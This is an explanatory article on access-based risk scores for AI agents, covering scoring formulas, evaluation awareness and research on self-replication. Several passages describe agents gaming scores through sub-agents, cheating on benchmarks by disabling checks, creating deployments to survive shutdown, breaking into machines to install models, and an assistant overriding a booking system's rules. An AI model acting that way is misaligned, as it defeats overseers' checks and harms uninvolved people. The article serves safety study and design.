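# Access-based risk scores for AI agents that know they are being scored

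## What an access-based risk score is and why an agent might respond to it

An access-based risk score is a number that predicts how much harm an AI agent could do, or how many copies of itself it could start, from the credentials and permissions it holds. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task by running commands, editing files or calling other services, with little human direction between steps. Organisations that run thousands of agents want such a score for much the same reason that lenders want credit scores, which is that they can't examine every case closely and have to decide before anything goes wrong. Credit scores also show a difficulty with this approach, because some borrowers who learn what goes into the score just move their debts around instead of paying them off.

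### A coding agent with a cloud account

Suppose a company assigns a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing software. The company's systems start a copy of a model and give it the task, some tools and some credentials. The score describes this running copy, which is called an *agent instance*. The same model may be running in a thousand other instances, each with its own task and access, so the company would learn little about any of them from a single score for the model.

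A *credential* is what the instance presents to a service to show who is calling, and a *permission* is something the service then lets the caller do. The billing instance has two credentials. A token for the code repository lets it read and change the billing code. A key for the cloud account lets it read log files and, inside a test environment, start virtual machines, which are rented computers that exist only in software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that possession of a static key like this one is enough to use it, because the service cannot tell the intended agent from anything else that has the key.

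The permission to start virtual machines matters to both predictions. An agent following a bad plan can use a machine to run up bills or direct traffic at someone else's servers. If the agent also has a paid API key for a model provider, it can use the same machine to run another copy of itself.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, illustrates how widely coding agents vary, from one that can list files but needs approval to read any of them, to one that browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases the result on its own. The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, both of which change across this range. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, and it depends on the agent's tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions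 and on how often a person has to approve a step. An access-based score measures the action-space and mostly leaves autonomy out.

### What access predicts, and what the score decides

Access is useful as a predictor because the record of it exists before the instance has done anything, whereas logs of behaviour come later and sometimes too late. Access also limits what the instance can do. Without write permission on the payroll database, an instance cannot itself alter the payroll, however capable the model is and whatever instructions it has picked up. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

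IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. It counts most facts about access, such as whether an agent can reach sensitive data or modify it as well as read it, toward impact. Autonomy and task complexity count toward likelihood. Access to external systems counts toward both, because an outside connection can leak data and let in hostile instructions. A score based only on access is therefore closer to an upper limit on the damage an agent could do than to a forecast of that damage.

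The ceiling also covers only what the instance does directly. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions induces a program with many to act for them. For example, the billing instance cannot release code to customers, but it can write code that a release agent will pick up and release.

An agent's list of permissions also doesn't follow closely from its task. Security practice asks for *least privilege*, which means granting only the permissions a task requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable at deployment. Until someone answers that question, an access-based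 score partly measures how freely the person who set up the account granted permissions.

An organisation uses the score by setting a *limit*. It restricts any instance that scores at or above the limit, or sends it for review. When more instances reach the limit than reviewers can handle, the reviewers also use the score to decide which to look at first. This ranking may matter more than the exact values. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the number of machine identities in enterprises at more than 80 for every human one, counting service accounts and automated scripts as well as agents.

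Kurtz and Krawiecka also propose a score for single access requests, with an automatic check between the score and the human reviewer. When a request scores above the threshold, the check tests whether it fits the agent's task. Requests that fit poorly are denied or sent to a person. Kurtz and Krawiecka add the check because human review is slow and attackers can flood reviewers with requests. They present the scheme as a design that nobody has yet validated.

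Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA includes, scores types of IT ticket rather than agents, and uses the scores to decide how much an agent may do. The scores depend on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent may not work on the last 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

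No common standard exists for scoring agents themselves. Published formulas count different things, and *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026), a catalogue of identity risks from the non-profit Kantara Initiative, leaves its entries unscored on the ground that each organisation should do its own scoring for each use.

### How agents differ from human account holders

Companies have reviewed their employees' access for decades, on the assumption that each person has one account, keeps it for months or years, and acts under their own name. Kantara Initiative lists ways in which agents break this assumption. An operator can start huge numbers of agents in a short time, and can fork or duplicate any of them. The limit was set with one account holder in mind, so if the company runs fifty copies of the billing instance, each copy may stay below it while the fifty together could start far more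 machines than anybody intended.

Some agent instances exist for only seconds, so a quarterly access review will miss them, and even a daily review will include only those running at the time. Their effects, and sometimes their credentials, outlast them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes identities that remain after an agent is gone, with dormant credentials that someone else can exploit.

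Some agents run on their users' permissions. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access company Immuta, starts an audit by asking whether an agent does this or has an identity of its own, as he explains in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He considers the problem different in kind from employees' "privilege creep", the gradual build-up of permissions that nobody withdrew when they changed jobs. An agent may work for several employees whose permissions differ, and may create another agent for part of the task. Scott speaks from experience and offers no figures, and his company has an interest in the subject. Still, anyone scoring an agent that serves five people has to choose whether to count all five sets of permissions or only those of the person it is serving at the moment, and the two choices can give very different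 scores.

Sub-agents, the agents that another agent creates to do part of its work, make the record even less clear. Surapani and colleagues describe how a sub-agent may receive only a partial account of the task, then call a service with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the person who made the request. They also describe tool-set drift, in which an agent approved to read a calendar, for example, later gains access to email or payments although nobody has released new code. If an employee's access grew in this way, their record would normally show a new role.

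Agents are easier to test than employees in one respect. An operator can restart the same model from the same position with a single detail changed and compare what it does, which is impossible with an employee.

### Kinds of access

A score needs a more exact vocabulary than "what the agent can get at". The table applies five terms to the billing instance.

| Term | Meaning | For the billing instance |
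|---|---|---|
| Held access | The permissions an instance has at the moment of scoring | The repository, the logs, the test machines |
| Reachable access | Held access plus whatever the instance could obtain by using it | Also a database, if its password sits in the logs |
| Standing access | Permission that remains in force whether or not the instance is using it | The cloud key, valid until somebody cancels it |
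| Just-in-time access | Permission that a system grants on request for a short period and then withdraws | Twenty minutes of write access to a billing table |
| Pooled access | The combined permissions of instances that share credentials, results or work | Its own permissions plus those of the release agent |

One permission can fall under several of these headings. The cloud key is held and standing, and it becomes part of the pool once another instance has a copy.

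Security specialists generally prefer just-in-time access to standing access because a stolen credential that expires in twenty minutes is useful to a thief for at most twenty minutes. Kurtz and Krawiecka aim for "zero standing privilege", under which an agent has no credentials between tasks. This practice complicates scoring, because an instance that holds no credentials most of the time will look harmless in most snapshots, including one taken in the minute before it requests dangerous access.

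Scoring reachable access requires a map of what an agent's current access could lead to, whereas a list is enough for held access. Surapani and colleagues recommend that organisations keep "capability graphs", which record the tools an agent can call, the data sources that can influence it, the sub-agents it can create and the person responsible for it. Their recommendation is aimed at unregistered agents, but a score for reachable access could use the same record. To score pooled access, the record would need to cover several instances at once. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, they shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update, so an agent's initial access was a poor guide to what it could use later.

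### When a lower score stops meaning a lower risk

Suppose the billing instance is close to the limit, mainly because it can start virtual machines. If it has finished its tests and gives up that permission for good, both its score and the harm it could do fall. This is *improvement*, and a designer should want more of it. If it gives up the permission but a sub-agent whose access nobody counts takes over the machines, the score falls by the same amount and the risk doesn't change. This is *gaming*, which means changing the inputs to a score without changing the risk the score is meant to predict.

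Whether a change counts as improvement depends on its effect on risk, whatever the instance's motive. Handing work to a sub-agent has the same effect on the score whether the instance does it for speed or to stay under the limit. Some cases are harder to judge, such as when an instance returns a permission that it can get back within a minute. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the system would ever refuse the second request, which affects the instance's reachable access but doesn't show in its held access.

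Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target. A record of permissions becomes a target as soon as an agent with a lower score is interrupted less.

An instance can game its score only if it knows or guesses that it has one, gains from a low score, and can easily change an input. An instance "knows" about the score if information about it affects what the instance does, and it "gains" if a low score helps it achieve whatever its training and instructions direct it to achieve. Neither word, as used here, implies anything about an inner life.

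An agent can learn about its score during ordinary work. It may read the company's security policy while looking for something else, or receive an error message that gives the score as the reason for a refusal. It may also infer a limit from the pattern of refusals. Researchers use the term *situational awareness* for a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, including how people judge it. This includes *evaluation awareness*, which means recognising that it is being tested, and there is evidence of it in current models. Even a wrong guess can affect behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may alter their behaviour to do well under evaluation even when no evaluation is active.

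A low score helps an agent finish its task by avoiding a review that would delay it, so the agent can benefit from a low score without wanting power or survival. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical case of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause restarts. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant tried to get its user into gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. This was a single incident and no score was involved, but it suggests that an agent may work around a rule simply to finish its task. A risk limit that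 gets in the way of a task is the same sort of obstacle as a booking rule.

How easily an instance can change its score depends on the score's inputs. It can easily give up a permission for a few minutes, or write a reassuring description of its own task if the score takes such descriptions into account. Altering the cloud provider's record of last week's activity ought to be very hard. If the operator fixes an instance's permissions at the start, and the instance can neither request more nor create sub-agents, it has little left to change, so it hardly matters what it knows about its score.

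The same three conditions can hold for people. A developer whose agent keeps stopping at the limit knows about the score, wants the interruptions to end, and can split the agent into three smaller ones in an afternoon. Each new agent scores lower, but their combined access is the same as before. This doesn't require any model to infer anything about the score.

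## Deciding what the score predicts and calculating it

Nobody can tell gaming from improvement until the designer of a score specifies which risk it should predict. An access-based score could predict the damage an agent would do by making a mistake, the damage an attacker could do by taking control of it, or the number of copies it could start. A permission that matters a lot for one of these may hardly matter for another, so the designer has to choose the risk before deciding how to calculate the score.

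### Mistakes, hijacking and copies

Suppose a support agent can read every customer record and send email outside the company, but can't change or delete anything. Its most likely mistake is to send one customer's details to another, but an attacker who controlled it could email out the whole database. A second agent can delete test databases but has no outside connection. A mistake by this agent could destroy a week of the developers' work, but an attacker would gain little by controlling it. The second agent should score higher than the first if the score is meant to predict mistakes, and lower if it is meant to predict hijacking.

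An access-based score is probably better suited to hijacking than to mistakes, because it estimates the most damage that an agent's permissions allow. An attacker will aim for that maximum, while an agent that makes a mistake will usually do much less damage.

The usual way to hijack an agent is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads. To deal with this, *RATION* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, treats the user's request and the agent's configuration as trustworthy, and anything the agent reads from outside as possibly hostile. For each task, the system derives a policy from the request and from records of similar tasks. A monitor then checks every tool call against the policy and adds up risk during the task. In one example, the agent may email only an address that the user authorised, and may make only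 a limited number of calls that write data or run programs. When an injected instruction leads the agent to try another address, the monitor blocks the email, and the agent returns to the user's task. The running total is based on the agent's behaviour, so it is available later than an access-based score.

### What an agent needs to start a copy

The third target needs a definition of a copy. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, uses a scale that starts with copying files inside a working directory. Higher levels include starting new local processes that run the agent's code, replicating into neighbouring virtual machines, and spreading across a network. A company worried about its computing bill might count a new local process as a copy, while one worried about losing control of an agent would care more about copies that keep running after the company switches off the original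 machine.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define self-replication strictly. The copy must run separately on a device the system has access to, work as well as the original, and survive if the original stops. They therefore tested mainly models with *weights* (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and sell access through an API, so a copied agent that relies on such an API stops working when the provider turns the server off. They asked each system to get into the target device, transfer its code and weights, start the model there, and start the agent program that uses it. Eleven of 32 systems succeeded in at least one of ten trials.

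Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, do count copies that rely on an API. Their formal definition mentions copying the weights, but in their experiments a hosted model needs to copy only the agent program and its configuration. Each instance of an open-weight model had 16 processor cores, 256 GiB of memory and four high-end GPUs, the specialised chips that run large models. Each instance of a hosted model had 8 cores, 32 GiB of memory and no GPU. An account with a quota of 16 such GPUs could therefore run four copies of an open-weight model, while copies that use a hosted model need no GPU quota. Predicting the *number* of copies therefore requires knowing the account's quotas as well as its permissions.

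Zhang and colleagues placed their agents in a managed Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many machines and keeps a set number of instances of each program running. The agents had command-line control of the cluster and access to files, operating manuals and old logs. Their first task was to keep a service healthy as requests surged, which an agent could do by running more instances of its own service. An agent needed only one permission to start a copy. A score based only on permission to rent machines or read weights could miss this permission, because neither appears in the permission's name.

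*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task in the same kind of cluster. An automatic process kept shutting down instances of the agent's service, and the agent had to keep the service available. To succeed, it had to create a separate deployment that the process would not reach. In one run, the agent first asked for more instances of the existing service, then created a second deployment from the same software when the first kept shrinking. Kubernetes has separate permissions for resizing a deployment and creating one, so an operator can grant the first and withhold the second. A score for copies should count the two permissions separately.

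These agents had the permissions they needed from the start, but those in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) did not. Each agent had the weights on its own machine and a network route to a second machine that it had no permission to use. The researchers instructed it to break in and install a working model there. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 29 (81%) of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse. The second machines were easy targets, each with a single known type of weakness and no defences. Even so, the result means that an agent may be able to get computing power it has no permission to use.

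In some runs of the same study, the agent downloaded public weights from the internet instead of copying those it had. Claude and GPT models cannot copy their own weights, so in their runs the agent installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which isn't strictly a copy of the agent. A designer has to decide whether to count only copies of the agent or any capable model it could start. Under the second definition, ordinary internet access may be enough to obtain the weights.

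Access is a poor predictor of whether an agent will start copies, or how many. In Zhang and colleagues' first task, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b each made at least one copy in all ten trials. Qwen made more copies than the task required every time, and Claude never did. In the shutdown task, Claude overused copies in 90% of trials and Qwen in none. The cluster was the same, so a score based on access would have been the same too. Access also doesn't reflect skill. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in only 6% of its runs, with the same starting access as its successor. A score for copies can at best list the agents that have the means to make them, and that list goes out of date as models improve.

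### Scoring impact, autonomy and tools

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents in financial institutions. It has three inputs.

- *Impact*, I, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest financial or operational harm from a wrong output. An agent that only looks up information gets 1. An agent that can write directly to a trading system, with nobody confirming its actions, gets 10.
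- *Autonomy*, A, runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.
- *Tool complexity*, T, is a sum over the agent's declared tools. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads from an outside service adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. The total cannot exceed 20.

The definition of impact covers both the agent's own errors and wrong outputs that an attacker induces, so the score merges the first two targets. It has no separate input for copies. Permission to start a virtual machine would presumably count as a reversible change, worth 2.5, because somebody can shut the machine down. That value might be fair for the machine, but it is poor for a model that has since moved elsewhere.

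The formula is

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T.

The example inventory lists 17 agents, the first of which places trades. It has I = 10, A = 5 and T = 13. A T of 13 could come from two tools that make irreversible changes, one that makes reversible changes and one that reads internal data. The agent's score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 30 + 5.2 = 35.2. This matches the published value, and the other 16 rows follow the same formula. The highest possible score is 38. Agents at 28.5 or above are in Tier 1 and face the strictest testing, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

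Tools contribute only 5.2 of the trading agent's 35.2 points. Access also affects the impact rating, since write access to a trading system earns a 10, but a person has to make that judgement. The top impact rating assumes that nobody confirms the agent's actions, which the autonomy rating also measures.

Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool total because a simple sum would rank agents by how many tools they have. Their example is an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. Its tool weights add up to 30, so adding them to I × A would give 32. With the cap and the blend, it scores 9.2, well inside Tier 3. They argue that this prevents a form of gaming because tools can add at most 8 points and Tier 2 starts at 15.2.

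The argument holds for an agent whose other inputs are near zero, but not for one close to a tier boundary. The agent that reports on the bank's capital scores 29, with 24 points from impact and autonomy and 5 from tools, which puts it in Tier 1. If it lost one tool that makes reversible changes, worth 2.5 points, it would score 28 and fall to Tier 2. Seven of the 17 agents would drop a tier without their tools. An agent near a boundary could therefore get lighter testing by handing one tool to a sub-agent.

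The cap can also hide a dangerous new tool. Suppose the document indexer gains a tool that can make wire transfers. Its tool total rises from 30 to 35, but the cap holds T at 20, and the score stays at 9.2 until somebody revises the impact rating. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) uses an agent's most dangerous tool instead of a sum, together with autonomy, data sensitivity, external exposure, persistent memory and weak governance, such as missing approvals or logs. The indexer's new tool would count immediately, and an agent couldn't lower its score by dropping minor tools. But a measure based on the single most dangerous tool doesn't capture what two moderately dangerous tools can do together.

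### Scoring combinations of attributes

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that ordinary access rules miss the risk that arises when acceptable attributes of a request occur together. This is the main reason for their score, which is part of a larger framework called the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy. Ordinary rules check each attribute separately, or require several conditions to hold at once, and then allow or deny the request. Kurtz and Krawiecka compare an agent that asks to send an email with one that asks to send financial projections to an outside recipient at an unusual hour. The credential and the permission may be identical in both cases.

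They propose scoring each request on the sensitivity of the data, how hard the action is to reverse, how far the request departs from the agent's usual behaviour, and how well it fits the agent's task. Reading data can also be irreversible, since nobody can take back a secret once an outsider has seen it. Each organisation would put the four values on a common scale and combine them using its own weights. A government contractor might give most weight to data sensitivity, and a bank to irreversibility.

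Kurtz and Krawiecka don't specify how the function should combine the values. Applied to their example, a weighted sum adds the same amount for an unusual recipient whether the attachment is a lunch menu or the financial projections. To make the recipient matter more when the data is sensitive, the organisation has to multiply the two values or add a term that depends on both. They also cite a security framework from the software company Databricks, in which an attack needs privileged access, untrusted input and a way to send data out. If all three are necessary, removing any one prevents the attack. Multiplying their values reflects this because the product, unlike the sum, is zero whenever any one value is zero.

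### Inputs an agent can change, and the missing validation

In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, the business owner sets the impact rating and the chief risk officer countersigns it. The autonomy rating depends on how people supervise the agent. The agent has little direct influence over either rating. The tool total is easier for the agent to change, because the system reads it from configuration files and counts only declared tools. A coding agent with write access to those files could alter its own entry. Even without that access, it could write a script that does the work of a missing tool, or pass the work to another agent. A general command line counts as one tool, however many things the agent can do with it.

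The inputs that Kurtz and Krawiecka propose vary just as much in how far the agent can influence them. The organisation classifies its data, and the service largely determines whether an action is reversible. But the agent's usual behaviour is judged from its own history, so a gradual change in what it does can make a risky request look normal. The check on task fit uses the agent's current context, which the agent helps to write. Kurtz and Krawiecka require the model that does this check to run outside the agent's control and separately from its reasoning, because an injected instruction could otherwise mislead both the agent and the checking model. They regard that separation as an unsolved engineering problem.

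Nobody has tested either scheme against what agents later did. Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation in which they made the trading agent fail a test, and the system blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or through other agents. The blocking rule guarantees this result for any set of scores, so it doesn't show that agents with high scores cause more harm.

Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents by two methods and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The two formulas agree reasonably well, but both could be wrong in the same way, and the researchers did not compare either ranking with a record of incidents. They also made 33 artificial changes to the agents' declared records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software identified every change, but it could do so because the changes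 were in those records, where undeclared access would not have appeared.

### A fleet of five agents

Suppose a company runs five agents and wants to know which of them could start a copy of its model. The company has trained the model further on its own data, so the weights exist only in its internal storage. It gives 4 points for permission to start computing jobs, 3 for reading a credential store, 2 for loading the model weights and 1 for internet access. It then adds up the points for the access each agent holds and sets the limit at 6.

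| Agent | Held access | Score | At or above the limit of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computing (4), model weights (2), internet (1) | 7 | Yes |
| B | Credential store (3) | 3 | No |
| C | Computing (4) | 4 | No |
| D | Model weights (2), internet (1) | 3 | No |
| E | Nothing standing | 0 | No |

The company reviews only A, which is correct if only held access counts, since A is the only agent with both the weights and a machine to run a copy on. The score doesn't cover what B could reach with the credentials it can read, what E may request a minute later, or what C and D could do together. D's low score is doubtful even when D works alone, because D has the weights and a network connection, but no permission to use a second machine. Air and colleagues gave their agents roughly the same access.

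Adding points also ranks agents badly. A sixth agent with computing, the credential store and internet access would score 8, more than A, but it couldn't start a copy without a route to the weights, such as a password in the store. Reviewers who began with the highest score would look at this agent before A. Of the sixteen possible combinations of the four permissions, seven reach the limit, but only four of those include both computing and the weights. The other three are false alarms for this target, unless the agent can get the missing permission.

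Different points would remove these false alarms. With 4 each for computing and the weights, 1 each for the other two permissions and a limit of 8, the company would flag exactly the agents that hold both computing and the weights. But no choice of points works if the company wants the same score to also flag agents that can send out stolen credentials, which takes the credential store and internet access. If c, w, s and i are the points for computing, the weights, the credential store and internet access, and L is the limit, then flagging both dangerous pairs requires c + w ≥ L and s + i ≥ L, so the four numbers must add up to at least 2L. An agent with only computing and the credential store can do neither of these dangerous things with the access it holds, and neither can an agent with only the weights and internet access. To avoid flagging either agent, the company needs c + s < L and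 w + i < L, so the same four numbers must also add up to less than 2L.

The company can avoid the contradiction by keeping a separate score for each danger, or by checking for each dangerous pair before adding up points. Checking for access to both computing and the weights would flag A but not the agent with 8 points.

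## Finding out whether agents notice scoring and act on it

A company will get misleading scores if its agents change what they request once they know about the score, even if it has chosen its points and limits well. There are three separate questions here: whether a model can tell that it is being judged, whether knowing this changes what it does, and whether knowing this changes the permissions that an access-based score counts. An experiment on one doesn't settle the others. There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, but much less agreement about what they do as a result. The main studies in that dispute measured answers, refusals and rule-breaking, so they offer only indirect evidence about permissions.

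### Recognising a test

One way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to show it the record of an interaction and ask. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary chats and coding sessions. Most of the 20 candidate questions asked about the purpose of the interaction, but a few were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world. For each model, the researchers used a fifth of the records to find the combination of up to five questions that worked best. A record's score is the share of those questions that the model answers with "evaluation".

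Li and colleagues report the results as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, so later models can probably do better. Tests of agents may also be easier to recognise than other tests. They cite earlier work by Needham and colleagues in which the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

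Some of this may be recognition of a writing style. In a separate comparison, every model rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use, and which model wrote a session explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues developed a correction for this, but the range above doesn't include it. Asking also suggests the idea of a test, which an agent might never consider while fixing a billing bug. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

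From one model version to the next, recognition of a test when asked can rise while unprompted mentions of it fall. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction, the detection rate was 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only unprompted mentions would therefore have suggested that the newer model noticed less.

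Researchers can also check a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for signs that it recognizes an evaluation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described ordinary use or an evaluation, and averaged the difference in activations across the pairs. The average gives a direction, and the position of a new prompt's activations along that direction measures how much the prompt resembles an evaluation. At each model's best layer, this measure separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, but at several other layers it did worse than chance.

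The models rarely wrote about being tested. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and the internal measure barely predicted which prompts would produce such signs, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four of the models toward the evaluation side, those models mentioned tests more often, so the direction has some influence on what a model writes. They did not test whether it changes safety behaviour.

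It is also unclear whether a measure like this detects recognition. Heidari and colleagues checked it against the source of each prompt, but a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request. To address this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to leave tests out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using ten measures of the same general kind, including two from the earlier work that Heidari and colleagues had followed, as well as two other methods. None of these predicted the sign reliably.

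That result may not carry over to agents. The trained model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but to almost none of its outputs on two sets of agent tasks. Even when told in the prompt that the task was an evaluation, it added the sign to only 6.3% of outputs on one set and 0.4% on the other. The model may have failed to recognise the agent tasks as tests, or it may have recognised them and not applied its training. Either way, a designer has no reliable way to show that an agent is unaware of its score, and an agent not mentioning its score is weak evidence that it is unaware.

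### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Three studies tested whether a reasoning model behaves differently because it has written in its *chain of thought*, the text it produces before answering, that it is in a test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted such statements into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers, according to Donnelly and colleagues. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) also inserted and removed statements, but they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and found that awareness of a test made these actions less common.

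Aranguri and Bloom (2026) tested Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, using a method from *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026). They took a sentence in which the model had written that it was in a test, and had the model continue from just before the sentence and from just after it. Kimi refused more often when the sentence was included. The earlier reasoning was the same in both cases, so the sentence must have caused the difference.

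Refusing harmful requests and avoiding covert actions both make a model look safer, so the results for Kimi and for covert actions are in the same direction. The dispute is mostly about the effect's size and how widely it holds. Differences in what was measured could explain part of the dispute, since a remark about a test might lead an undecided model to refuse a dangerous request without changing its answer to an ordinary question.

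The effect may also depend on the kind of test the model identifies. Zhuang and Aranguri ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. It refused in 34.7% of the runs in which it didn't mention a test, 42.6% of those in which it identified a test of its abilities, such as following instructions, and 79.8% of those in which it identified a test of its safety. The requests themselves could explain part of this difference, since an alarming request may prompt both a remark about safety testing and a refusal.

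To check, they took runs in which the model had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning with a remark about testing, and let it continue. In their main comparison, the refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points higher after a remark about testing the model's ability to refuse than after one about testing whether it could follow complex instructions. A study that mixes the two kinds of remark could therefore find little average effect, even if each kind has a substantial one.

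A model may also make a remark again after it has been removed. When Zhuang and Aranguri tried the before-and-after method on Qwen3-32B, 66% of the continuations that started before the remark made the same kind of remark anyway, usually within a few sentences. Both groups therefore contained similar reasoning, so comparing them could not show much. The same problem would hide an effect in any experiment that deletes a remark and lets the model continue, if the model behaves like Qwen rather than Kimi.

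If a model recognises a test without writing this down, editing its written reasoning leaves the recognition in place. Some researchers have instead changed the model's activations and seen its safety behaviour change, but this may affect refusals directly rather than through recognition of the test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then held 5,000 of those neurons at their usual level for the other sentences. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused less.

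Refusals fell even in runs where the model had not mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues estimate that the absence of such remarks explains only 4–10% of the fall. About half of the fall came from the part of the neurons' output that feeds directly into refusing, since refusals partly recovered when they left that part unchanged. The small share explained by missing remarks fits the small effects that Knecht and colleagues found for written remarks. Recognizing a test without saying so may still affect QwQ-32B's refusals, but these results don't show that it does.

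The operator of a score has no reason to edit an agent's reasoning, but can easily tell the agent about the score. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment closer to that situation. The task measured how far a model's own values bias its answers, and a note at the start of each prompt said that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. With the note, the models mentioned tests more often and their bias fell sharply. A designer should probably give this result more weight than the results from editing reasoning, although a note like this may work partly as an instruction to be careful.

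The effect may change as developers train a model further, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, can strengthen behaviour that depends on oversight. Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found this in *Training Natural Schemers*, using models to which they had first given traits that favour such behaviour.

### Agents that gamed their test scores

Agents have gamed tests of their skill, which gives some idea of what they do when a score depends on something they can change. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its own agent tests for such gaming. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. Like gaming, cheating in this sense doesn't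 depend on the agent's motive.

Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating, and CAISI found both. In *solution contamination*, an agent finds information that gives away the answer. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

| Test | What some agents did | Share of records with a success due to cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Looked up published solutions | 0.3% |
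| SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks that the code was failing | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a set of known security flaws | Crashed the server by overloading it, without using the flaw | 4.8% |

These rates are low, but successful cheating depends on the test as well as the agent. In CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models whose Cybench records CAISI checked for guessing had guessed at the answer to at least one puzzle, and no guess worked. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests that would grade their code, but this had no effect because the scoring system restored the original tests first. An access-based score can be protected in a similar way by reading permissions from the cloud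 provider's records.

The agents could have done all of this without recognising a test. An agent told to make a server stop responding, for example, can follow that instruction by overloading the server. CAISI's cases are therefore better evidence that agents use whatever methods a task leaves available than that they respond to being judged. The cases also involve models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may cheat more or less often.

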